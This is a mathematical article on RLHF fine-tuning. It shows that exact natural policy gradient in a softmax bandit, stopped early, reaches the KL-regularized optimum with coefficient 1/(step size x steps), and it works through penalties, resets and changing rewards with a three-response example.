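# Early-stopped natural policy gradient and the path of KL-regularized optima

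## Fine-tuning as a choice among responses, and the KL-regularized optimum

KL regularization and early stopping both help keep a language model close to its starting point during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). KL regularization subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the model's behaviour departs from the original. Early stopping instead ends training before it converges. Of the training algorithms, the natural policy gradient, which corrects each update for its effect on the model's output probabilities, makes the two methods correspond most closely.

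Both matter most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that scores responses. In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and updates the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is only a proxy for what people want, so pushing it too high can make the responses worse, which is called overoptimization.

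### One prompt and a list of responses

Reinforcement learning usually deals with long chains of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Standard RLHF is simpler because, as Lambert points out, the prompts come from a fixed dataset, a response does not determine the next prompt, and the reward applies to the response as a whole. A one-step choice like this is called a bandit problem.

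The simplest version has one prompt and a finite list of complete responses, each with a fixed reward $r(y)$. The policy $\pi$ is the probability distribution over those responses. A softmax policy has one free number $\theta(y)$, the logit, for each response, and turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y)=\frac{e^{\theta(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\theta(y')}}.$$

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao et al., 2020) uses the same bandit set-up to explain its main ideas before moving on to problems with many states. A real language model, by contrast, builds a response token by token, has no separate parameter for each possible response, and is trained only on rewards for the responses it samples. But the bandit is useful because we can solve it exactly.

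As a small example, suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, with starting probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The model initially gives the worst response, A, most often, and its expected reward is 0.5.

### What the penalty measures

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began, is

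$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order of the distributions matters. Here the average is over the trained policy's responses. A response adds a lot to the divergence if it was rare under the reference and has become common, but adds nothing directly if the policy has stopped giving it.

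The policy that always answers C has divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\log 10\approx 2.30$ from the starting policy (all logarithms here are natural). In the other order, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence is infinite, because A and B have positive probability under the starting policy and none under the new one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) analyses a regularizer of this second kind, with the uniform distribution in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which grows without bound as the probability of any action approaches zero. The RLHF penalty uses the first order, so it stays finite when the policy drops responses.

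With a coefficient $\beta>0$ on the penalty, the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which optimizes the same objective without a separate reinforcement learning stage, uses $\beta = 0.1$ by default and $\beta = 0.5$ for summarization.

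Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from them will get unreliable scores. Without the penalty, the policy can also lose its diversity and collapse onto a few high-reward answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, focus mainly on the collapse. They point out that maximizing expected reward alone puts all the probability on the single highest-reward response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

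Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that translation or summarization may justify caring only about the single best output, though they still value a full distribution because it carries information about the model's uncertainty. Someone who wants varied answers could also try to include variety in the reward. The first reason seems stronger, since an unreliable reward model is a problem whether or not one values diversity.

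### Deriving the optimum

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and the way to find it is to rewrite the whole objective as one KL divergence. Start by taking out a factor of $-\beta$:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Since $r/\beta=\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

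This is nearly a KL divergence. The trouble is that the denominators do not sum to one. They sum to $Z_\beta=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so dividing by $Z_\beta$ gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{Z_\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z_\beta-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. By Gibbs' inequality, the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$. So $\pi_\beta$ is the unique maximizer, the KL-regularized optimum.

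Rafailov and colleagues give this derivation for an objective averaged over prompts. The average doesn't change the result as long as the policy can choose its distribution for each prompt separately. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory instead of a single response. The last equation also shows that any other policy falls short of the best possible value by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi_\beta$.

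In the example with $\beta=1$, the three weights are $0.6$, $0.3e\approx0.815$ and $0.1e^2\approx0.739$. They sum to about 2.154, and dividing each by this sum gives the optimum, about (0.28, 0.38, 0.34).

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from start | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| KL-regularized optimum | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
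| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

At this coefficient, going all the way to the best response scores worse than not training at all.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, in which the reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ serves as the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of C against A are 1 to 6. The reward multiplies them by $e^2\approx7.4$, which makes C slightly more likely than A.

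Because only the odds between responses matter, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the optimum, as Rafailov and colleagues prove in a lemma. The optimum also depends on the rewards and the coefficient only through the ratio $r/\beta$. Doubling every reward and doubling $\beta$ gives the same policy, so a value of $\beta$ can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward.

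The exponential tilt of strength $s$ is the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s\,r(y)}$, and the KL-regularized optimum is the tilt of strength $s=1/\beta$. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, every factor $e^{r/\beta}$ goes to one and the optimum returns to the reference policy. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the odds of any response against one with a higher reward go to zero, so all the probability ends up on the highest-reward response. This is the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in the proportions they had under the reference. Between these two limits the optima form a curve called the tilting path. In the example, it runs from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) through (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) to (0, 0, 1).

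### The ordinary and the natural gradient

The formula for the optimum is not enough to produce a language model that follows it. The constant $Z_\beta$ is a sum over every possible response, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Korbak and colleagues add that the model may be unable to represent the optimum under any setting of its parameters. So developers approach the optimum in small steps, changing the parameters in a direction that raises the objective.

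The ordinary policy gradient is the plainest way to do that. It moves the parameters along the gradient of expected reward, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_{\theta_t}(y)\,r(y).$$

For the softmax bandit, Mei and colleagues give the gradient with respect to each logit as

$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current expected reward. Responses that beat the average go up and the rest go down, but the size of each push also depends on how often the policy already gives that response. At the start of the example the gradient is (−0.30, 0.15, 0.15). C beats the average by three times as much as B does, yet the two logits rise by the same amount, because C is three times as rare.

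The two most important algorithms in current practice build on this gradient, and Lambert describes both in detail. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch of sampled responses, and drops a sample's contribution once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction in the desired direction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps that cut-off but compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, so it needs no extra network to predict rewards.

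The direction of steepest ascent depends on how we measure the length of a step. The ordinary gradient is the steepest direction when length is measured in the parameters, here the logits, but steps of equal length in the logits can change the policy by very different amounts. Adding 1 to the logit of a response with probability 0.6 moves the policy by a KL divergence of about 0.095, while adding 1 to the logit of a response with probability 0.001 moves it by about 0.001.

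The natural policy gradient measures the length of a step by KL divergence instead. For a small change $\delta$ in the parameters,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F(\theta)\,\delta,$$

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)^\top\right].$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It appears when we expand $\log\pi_{\theta+\delta}(y)$ to second order in $\delta$ and average over $\pi_\theta$. The first-order term averages to zero because probabilities sum to one, and for the same reason the second-order term gives $F$. Swapping the two policies in the divergence gives the same result to second order, so the direction of the KL divergence doesn't matter for very small steps.

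Let $g$ be the ordinary gradient. Among all steps $\delta$ with the same small value of $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, the step that gains the most reward, $g^\top\delta$, must have $g$ proportional to $F\delta$. When $F$ has an inverse, the best direction is therefore $F^{-1}g$. If we use ordinary distance instead of KL, the same argument gives $g$ itself.

The softmax policy has one complication. Its Fisher matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top$, and this matrix has no inverse, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the policy unchanged, so a step in that direction has zero length. Agarwal and colleagues therefore define the update with the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse $F^\dagger$, which inverts $F$ in all the other directions and sets this one to zero:

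$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,F(\theta_t)^\dagger\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_{\theta_t}(y)\,r(y).$$

Natural policy gradient goes back to work by Sham Kakade in the early 2000s. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also describes it as steepest ascent with respect to the underlying structure of the parameter space.

### Running without a penalty

Neither update includes $\beta$, and with exact gradients both converge to the maximum raw reward. Mei and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient, with a suitable step size, closes the gap to the best achievable reward at a rate of $1/t$, even though expected reward is not a concave function of the logits. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the natural gradient converges from a uniform initial policy. Without early stopping, the policy in the example approaches one that always answers C.

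Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as the field has shifted from human preferences towards rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and that many codebases for training reasoning models turn the penalties off entirely. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using a penalty often changes little compared with stopping the run once the KL divergence reaches a threshold.

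An unpenalized run in the example starts at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the optimum for infinite $\beta$, and moves toward (0, 0, 1), the optimum as $\beta$ goes to zero. The run and the tilting path therefore have the same endpoints, but they could still differ in between. For natural gradient ascent in continuous time, *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) links the whole trajectory to a family of regularized problems and calls this the central path property. Actual training takes a finite number of steps of finite size. If such a run has no penalty and stops early, does it end at a KL-regularized optimum, and can we tell the $\beta$ of that optimum from the step size and the number of steps?

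## Natural policy gradient tilts the policy by the reward at every step

In the softmax bandit, the answer to both questions is yes. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$ from the reference policy, exact natural policy gradient reaches the KL-regularized optimum for $\beta=1/(\eta T)$. Doubling the training duration $\eta T$ therefore halves the corresponding penalty $\beta$. The proof uses only the softmax formula and one matrix multiplication.

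### From the gradient to the tilt

Raising one logit changes every probability, because the probabilities must still sum to one:

$$\frac{\partial \pi(y')}{\partial\theta(y)}=\pi(y')\bigl(\mathbf 1[y'=y]-\pi(y)\bigr).$$

Here $\mathbf 1[y'=y]$ is one if the two responses are the same and zero otherwise. Multiplying by $r(y')$ and summing over $y'$ gives the ordinary gradient,

$$g(y)=\pi(y)\,r(y)-\pi(y)\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,r(y')=\pi(y)\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr).$$

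For the Fisher matrix we need the gradient of $\log\pi(y)$. This is $e_y-\pi$, where $e_y$ is the vector with a one for response $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Averaging its product with itself over the policy's responses gives

$$F=\sum_y\pi(y)\,(e_y-\pi)(e_y-\pi)^\top=\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top.$$

Now multiply this matrix by the vector of rewards:

$$(Fr)(y)=\pi(y)\,r(y)-\pi(y)\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,r(y')=g(y).$$

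The ordinary gradient is the Fisher matrix times the rewards, so undoing that multiplication gives the rewards back. Only a constant added to every reward is lost, and the pseudo-inverse returns the version whose entries sum to zero. With $n$ responses in the list,

$$F^\dagger g=r-\frac1n\sum_y r(y).$$

At the start of the three-response example, the matrix is

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}0.24&-0.18&-0.06\\-0.18&0.21&-0.03\\-0.06&-0.03&0.09\end{pmatrix}.$$

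Multiplying it by the rewards (0, 1, 2) gives (−0.30, 0.15, 0.15), the ordinary gradient from before. The natural gradient is (−1, 0, 1), so C's logit rises one unit more than B's, and B's rises one unit more than A's, however rare C is.

Agarwal and colleagues write the same step in terms of the advantage, $r(y)-\bar r$, which measures how far a response's reward is above the policy's current average. In the example, the advantages are (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5). They differ from (−1, 0, 1) only by a constant, so the policy changes the same way.

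Adding $\eta r(y)$ to a logit multiplies the response's weight by $e^{\eta r(y)}$, so one step of natural policy gradient is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_t(y')\,e^{\eta r(y')}}.$$

As Agarwal and colleagues point out, this is the multiplicative weights update, a much older method from online learning in which a learner keeps a weight for each option and multiplies it by an exponential of the option's latest payoff. After $T$ steps the factors have multiplied together, and the denominators, which are the same for every response, only normalize the result:

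$$\pi_T(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta T r(y)}.$$

The KL-regularized optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If $\pi_0=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the two policies are the same when $1/\beta=\eta T$. This is the equivalence theorem.

The proof works for any step size. One step of size 5 ends at the same policy as fifty steps of size 0.1, and if the step size varies, $\eta T$ becomes the sum of the step sizes. This is stronger than the central path property from the last section. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* shows that natural gradient ascent in continuous time is at the optimum for coefficient $1/t$ at each time $t$. In the bandit, even large steps land on the curve of regularized optima, because every step adds a multiple of the same vector to the logits.

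The theorem also holds for many prompts if each has its own logits. The gradient for a prompt with probability $\rho(x)$ is scaled by $\rho(x)$, but so is that prompt's block of the Fisher matrix. The two factors cancel, so a rare prompt reaches the same $\beta$ as a common one. Agarwal and colleagues observe this cancellation for general problems with many states.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that varying the strength of the tilt traces out the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the reference model. So wherever an exact run stops, no other policy at the same divergence has a higher expected reward. Whether that is a good place to stop depends on how well the proxy reward tracks the gold reward.

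### Fifty steps of the example

With $\eta=0.1$, each step multiplies B's weight by $e^{0.1}\approx1.105$ and C's by $e^{0.2}\approx1.221$, while A's stays the same.

| Steps | Duration ηT | Matching β | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
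| 50 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 |

After ten steps, the policy is the same as the optimum for $\beta=1$ that we found earlier by solving the penalized problem directly, even though this run had no penalty.

B gains probability at first and then loses it. A response gains probability while its reward is above the policy's average reward, and that average passes B's reward of 1 at about the ninth step. C overtakes A at about the same time.

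The matching coefficient falls fast at first and slowly later. The first step takes it from infinity to 10, whereas going from 1 to 0.2 takes forty steps. Like any value of $\beta$, it is relative to the scale of the reward. If we doubled every reward and kept $\eta=0.1$, five steps would produce the policy that now takes ten, and the formula would correctly give $\beta=2$.

### Adding an explicit penalty

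Developers can also stop a penalized run early. To see where it ends, fold the penalty into the reward:

$$\tilde r(y)=r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

This penalized reward depends on the policy, so its derivative could in principle add a term to the gradient. The extra term is $-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)$, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. The earlier argument then goes through with $\tilde r$ in place of $r$. The natural gradient is $\tilde r$ up to a constant, and the step becomes

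$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\,e^{\eta r(y)}.$$

*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) derives this update for a bandit with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely. Apart from a constant, this bonus is the same as a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, so $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ drops out of the paper's formula.

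Suppose the current policy is an exponential tilt of the reference with strength $s$. Substituting $\pi_t\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{sr}$ into the update gives another tilt of the reference, with strength

$$s'=(1-\eta\beta)\,s+\eta.$$

Each step adds $\eta$, as in the unpenalized run, but first removes a fraction $\eta\beta$ of the tilt built up so far. Starting from $s=0$ and summing the geometric series gives

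$$s_T=\frac{1-(1-\eta\beta)^T}{\beta}.$$

The policy after $T$ penalized steps is therefore the optimum for an effective coefficient

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac1{s_T}=\frac{\beta}{1-(1-\eta\beta)^T}.$$

As long as $\eta\beta<1$, this is above $\beta$ and approaches it as the run continues. From the second step on, it is also above $1/(\eta T)$, because the penalized run has tilted the policy less than an unpenalized run of the same length.

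With $\eta=0.1$, $\beta=1$ and $T=10$, the penalty and the duration each correspond to a coefficient of 1 on their own. Since $0.9^{10}\approx0.349$, the tilt strength is about 0.651 and the effective coefficient is about 1.54, which is larger than either coefficient but smaller than their sum. The policy is (0.39, 0.37, 0.24), with an expected reward of 0.85. An unpenalized run reaches the same tilt strength about halfway between its sixth and seventh steps. After fifty penalized steps, the effective coefficient has fallen to 1.005, so close to the penalty's coefficient that further steps barely change the policy.

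Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remark that the KL penalty slows training in practice and may not even improve performance. In the exact bandit with a fixed reward, the penalty only slows the run and limits how far it goes, so the unpenalized run also passes through every policy that the penalized run reaches.

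The rate of convergence depends on $\eta\beta$. Cen and colleagues prove that the error in the log-probabilities shrinks at least as fast as $(1-\eta\tau)^t$, up to a constant, where $\tau$ is their coefficient on the entropy bonus. Their example has three actions with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a step size of 0.1, and a coefficient of 0.1 or 1. With a coefficient of 0.1, the error in the log-odds falls by 1% per step, so removing 99% of it takes 459 steps. With a coefficient of 1, the error falls by 10% per step, and the same reduction takes 44 steps.

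They point out that the run converges in a single iteration when $\eta=1/\tau$. The same holds here if $\eta\beta=1$, because the first step takes the tilt strength to $1/\beta$. Larger steps overshoot, leaving the effective coefficient below $\beta$ after the first step. So with a penalty, the training duration alone no longer determines the result. With $\beta=1$, ten steps of size 0.1 give a tilt strength of 0.651, while one step of size 1 gives a tilt strength of 1.

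### Path match and coefficient match

"Early stopping is equivalent to a KL penalty" can mean two things. Two training procedures have a path match if they pass through the same policies, possibly at different times. A coefficient match is stronger and requires a run of duration $\eta T$ to end at the optimum for $\beta=1/(\eta T)$. The exact unpenalized run has both properties. The penalized run follows the same path, but after ten steps its effective coefficient is 1.54, while $1/(\eta T)$ is 1.

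Given a policy, we can check whether it lies on the tilting path without knowing how long the training was. Rearranging the formula for a tilt of strength $s$ gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=s\,r(y)-\log Z,$$

where $Z$ is the normalizing constant. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, use the same identity in the other direction, to express the reward through its optimal policy. If we plot the log-ratio on the left against the reward, a policy on the path gives a straight line, and the slope is $s$. Points that do not lie on a line mean that the policy has left the path, and then no value of $\beta$ describes it.

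An entropy bonus is an example, unless the starting policy is uniform. With the bonus and no KL penalty, the run gives

$$\pi_T(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{(1-\eta\tau)^T}\,e^{s_T r(y)},\qquad s_T=\frac{1-(1-\eta\tau)^T}{\tau}.$$

The shrinking power flattens the starting policy while the exponential tilts it. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* calls a distribution of this form "tempered and tilted". In the example, ten steps of size 0.1 with $\tau=1$ give (0.22, 0.34, 0.44), compared with (0.39, 0.37, 0.24) under a KL penalty of the same size. The policy is off the path because the slope of the log-ratio differs between pairs, at 1.10 between A and B and 1.37 between B and C. C gained probability partly because of its reward and partly because it was rare under the starting policy.

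That flattening would probably harm a language model. Almost all possible strings of text are nonsense, and the reference gives each one a tiny probability. A pull towards the uniform distribution raises the probability of this nonsense along with that of the rare good answers.

### Changing rewards, resets and temporary penalties

So far the reward has stayed fixed. Developers sometimes change it, however. Ackermann and colleagues describe one remedy for an unreliable reward model, which is to keep updating it during training with data from the current policy, though they note that this can be costly. If step $t$ uses reward $r_t$ and step size $\eta_t$, the factors multiply as before and the exponent adds up the rewards:

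$$\pi_T(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\exp\Bigl(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,r_t(y)\Bigr).$$

This is the KL-regularized optimum for the average of the rewards, weighted by step size, with $\beta=1/\sum_t\eta_t$. The order of the rewards makes no difference.

Suppose the developers in our example discover after ten steps that B is the best response, so they correct the rewards from (0, 1, 2) to (0, 2, 1). After ten more steps, the exponents are (0, 3, 3) and the policy is (0.07, 0.70, 0.23). Twenty steps on the corrected rewards would have given C a probability of only 0.04. The difference arises because the exponents still include the incorrect rewards from the first ten steps, which further training can outweigh but not remove.

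With a KL penalty, each step removes a fraction $\eta\beta$ of the existing tilt, so a reward used $j$ steps before the last one has weight $\eta(1-\eta\beta)^j$ in the exponent. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, this weight shrinks by a tenth with every further step. Early stopping alone cannot reduce the influence of old rewards in this way. If the rewards change by more than a rescaling, the two methods will generally follow different paths.

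Developers can also change the reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues study reference resets, a method from earlier work that moves the reference of the KL penalty during training. In the bandit we can follow what happens if each reset makes the current policy the new reference. Training to convergence with coefficient $\beta$ gives the tilt $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Training to convergence again, now with that policy as the reference, multiplies in another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. When the $k$-th converged round ends, and the $k$-th reset takes place, the policy is proportional to

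$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k r(y)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for $\beta/k$ relative to the original reference. Ten rounds with $\beta=1$ end at the same policy as one long run with $\beta=0.1$.

If each round stops after $T$ steps instead of converging, it adds a tilt of $s_T$, and $k$ rounds add $k\,s_T$. If the reference is reset after every step, each round adds $s_1=\eta$, the same as with no penalty, because the KL divergence is at its minimum when the policy equals the reference, so its gradient there is zero. If the reference follows the policy closely enough, the penalty does not limit how far the policy can eventually move.

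A third change is to apply the penalty early and then remove it. One might expect a cautious start to steer the run towards better policies, but in the exact bandit it only causes a delay. If the penalty lasts for $T_1$ steps and the run goes on for $T_2$ steps without it, the final tilt strength is

$$s=\frac{1-(1-\eta\beta)^{T_1}}{\beta}+\eta T_2.$$

Ten penalized steps with $\eta=0.1$ and $\beta=1$ cover as much of the path as 6.5 unpenalized ones. After the penalty ends, the run passes through the same policies as one that never had a penalty, about 3.5 steps later. There may be other reasons for a cautious start in real training, and experiments with resets and changing penalties can test whether they matter.

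The next table compares these choices after fifty steps of size 0.1, using the original rewards. The effective coefficient is relative to the starting policy.

| Penalty | Tilt strength | Effective coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| β = 1 for the first 10 steps only | 4.65 | 0.21 |
| β = 1, with a reference reset every 10 steps | 3.26 | 0.31 |
| β = 1 throughout | 0.99 | 1.01 |

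All four runs train for the same duration and end on the tilting path, but their effective coefficients differ by a factor of five. Only the run without a penalty has the coefficient predicted from its duration.

### What the result needs from RLHF

Applying the theorem to fine-tuning a language model requires six premises. Together they are enough for both a path match and a coefficient match, although some are stricter than necessary.

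1. **The run starts at the reference policy.** An unpenalized run tilts whatever policy it starts from, so it ends at an optimum for a penalty towards $\pi_0$. If developers measure divergence from some other model, the theorem does not apply to that measurement. This premise is usually easy to meet, because developers can take the starting model as the reference.

2. **The reward is fixed.** If it changes, the run follows the accumulated rewards instead. A change in scale alone does less damage, since rewards of $c_t\,r(y)$ at step $t$ still give a tilt by $r$, with strength $\sum_t\eta_t c_t$. The run keeps its path match, but we can no longer read the coefficient from the step sizes.

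3. **Whole responses are the actions, or the steps are very small.** The bandit treats a whole response as one action, but a language model produces it token by token. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually apply the reward model's score at the end of the response and spread the KL penalty over the tokens. Spreading the penalty does not change the objective, because the log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the whole response. A natural gradient step on the tokens' logits, on the other hand, need not equal a step on the logits of whole responses. Very small steps come close to continuous time, where the central path property covers problems with many states.

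4. **The updates are true natural gradients.** The proof depends on the inverse of the Fisher matrix at the current policy. Nika and colleagues analyse an update for RLHF that, in their words, "resembles natural policy gradient", but the matrix they invert comes from the features of the responses and does not contain the policy's probabilities. With one prompt and a separate feature for each response, that matrix is the identity, and the update reduces to the ordinary gradient. Cen and colleagues note that PPO can be seen as a generalization of natural policy gradient. That doesn't guarantee that it takes the same steps.

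5. **The model can represent any distribution over responses.** A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. Agarwal and colleagues show that the natural gradient step then solves a regression problem. It finds the change in the parameters that best fits the advantages, on average over the responses that the policy gives, and the policy moves by this fit. The full premise is more than the theorem requires, since the model only has to represent the tilts along the path. Nika and colleagues give a sufficient condition for policies whose logits are linear in a set of features. If the reference is such a policy and the policy's features can express everything that the reward's features can, then a KL-regularized optimum is also such a policy. In that case the regression has no error, and each step is the same tilt as before.

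6. **The expectations are exact.** The bandit run uses the reward of every response at every step, whereas RLHF scores a sample. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) studies a version that keeps the multiplicative update but puts estimated values in the exponent. Estimation errors then act like a changing reward. Errors that average to zero partly cancel over the run, while a consistent error grows in proportion to the training duration. With regularization the errors stay bounded: Cen and colleagues prove that their method still converges until it reaches an error floor, which is proportional to the size of the estimation error.

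## Why the match is exact, and what changes when responses are built token by token

Early stopping matches the KL penalty exactly in the softmax bandit because expected reward is linear in the probabilities. Each response contributes its probability times its reward, regardless of the rest of the policy. Most problems where people stop training early lack this property. In least-squares regression, for example, early stopping only approximates the usual penalty. In text generation, expected reward is linear in the probabilities of whole responses, but a language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and expected reward is not linear in the probabilities of those choices.

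### A gradient that stays the same

If we write the rewards as a vector $r$, expected reward is $r\cdot\pi$, and its gradient with respect to the probabilities is $r$ at every policy. Apart from a normalizing constant, each step of natural policy gradient adds $\eta r$ to the log-probabilities, so they move in a straight line.

The logarithm comes from the KL divergence, which belongs to a family of distance measures called Bregman divergences. Each member of the family starts from a convex function $\phi$:

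$$D_\phi(u,v)=\phi(u)-\phi(v)-\nabla\phi(v)\cdot(u-v).$$

The divergence is the height of $\phi$ at $u$ above its tangent at $v$. Taking $\phi(u)=\tfrac12\|u\|^2$ gives half the squared distance between $u$ and $v$. Taking the negative entropy, $\phi(u)=\sum_i u_i\log u_i$, gives the KL divergence between probability distributions. The gradient $\nabla\phi$ gives a new set of coordinates, which for the negative entropy are the log-probabilities plus one.

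*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, by Johannes Müller and Semih Cayci, has a short proof of the central path property that works for any suitable $\phi$. Suppose we want to maximize a linear objective $c\cdot x$ over a polytope, a region with flat sides such as the set of probability distributions on a list. We start at a point $x_0$ inside it. With a penalty of coefficient $1/t$, the objective is

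$$c\cdot x-\frac1t D_\phi(x,x_0),$$

and its gradient is $c-\frac1t\bigl(\nabla\phi(x)-\nabla\phi(x_0)\bigr)$. At an optimum inside the polytope, this gradient has no component along any direction $v$ in which we can move without leaving the polytope. (For probability distributions, these are the directions whose entries sum to zero.) The optimum therefore satisfies

$$\bigl(\nabla\phi(x)-\nabla\phi(x_0)\bigr)\cdot v=t\,c\cdot v.$$

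Now remove the penalty and climb $c\cdot x$ in continuous time, using the second derivatives of $\phi$ to measure the length of small steps. The velocity $\dot x_t$ of this flow satisfies

$$v\cdot\nabla^2\phi(x_t)\,\dot x_t=c\cdot v.$$

The left side is the rate of change of $\nabla\phi(x_t)\cdot v$. The right side never changes, so integrating from 0 to $t$ gives

$$\bigl(\nabla\phi(x_t)-\nabla\phi(x_0)\bigr)\cdot v=t\,c\cdot v.$$

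This is the same condition as before, and because the penalized objective is concave, any point that satisfies it is an optimum. The flow at time $t$ is therefore at the optimum for coefficient $1/t$. The second derivatives of the negative entropy are $1/\pi(y)$. They give small steps the same length as the Fisher matrix does, so this flow is the continuous-time version of natural policy gradient.

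The integration step in the proof uses the linearity of the objective. For a general objective $f$, the right side becomes $\int_0^t\nabla f(x_s)\cdot v\,ds$, which adds up the gradients over the whole run. The condition for the penalized optimum instead has $t\,\nabla f(x)\cdot v$, the duration times the gradient at the final point. The two agree when the gradient is constant but generally differ.

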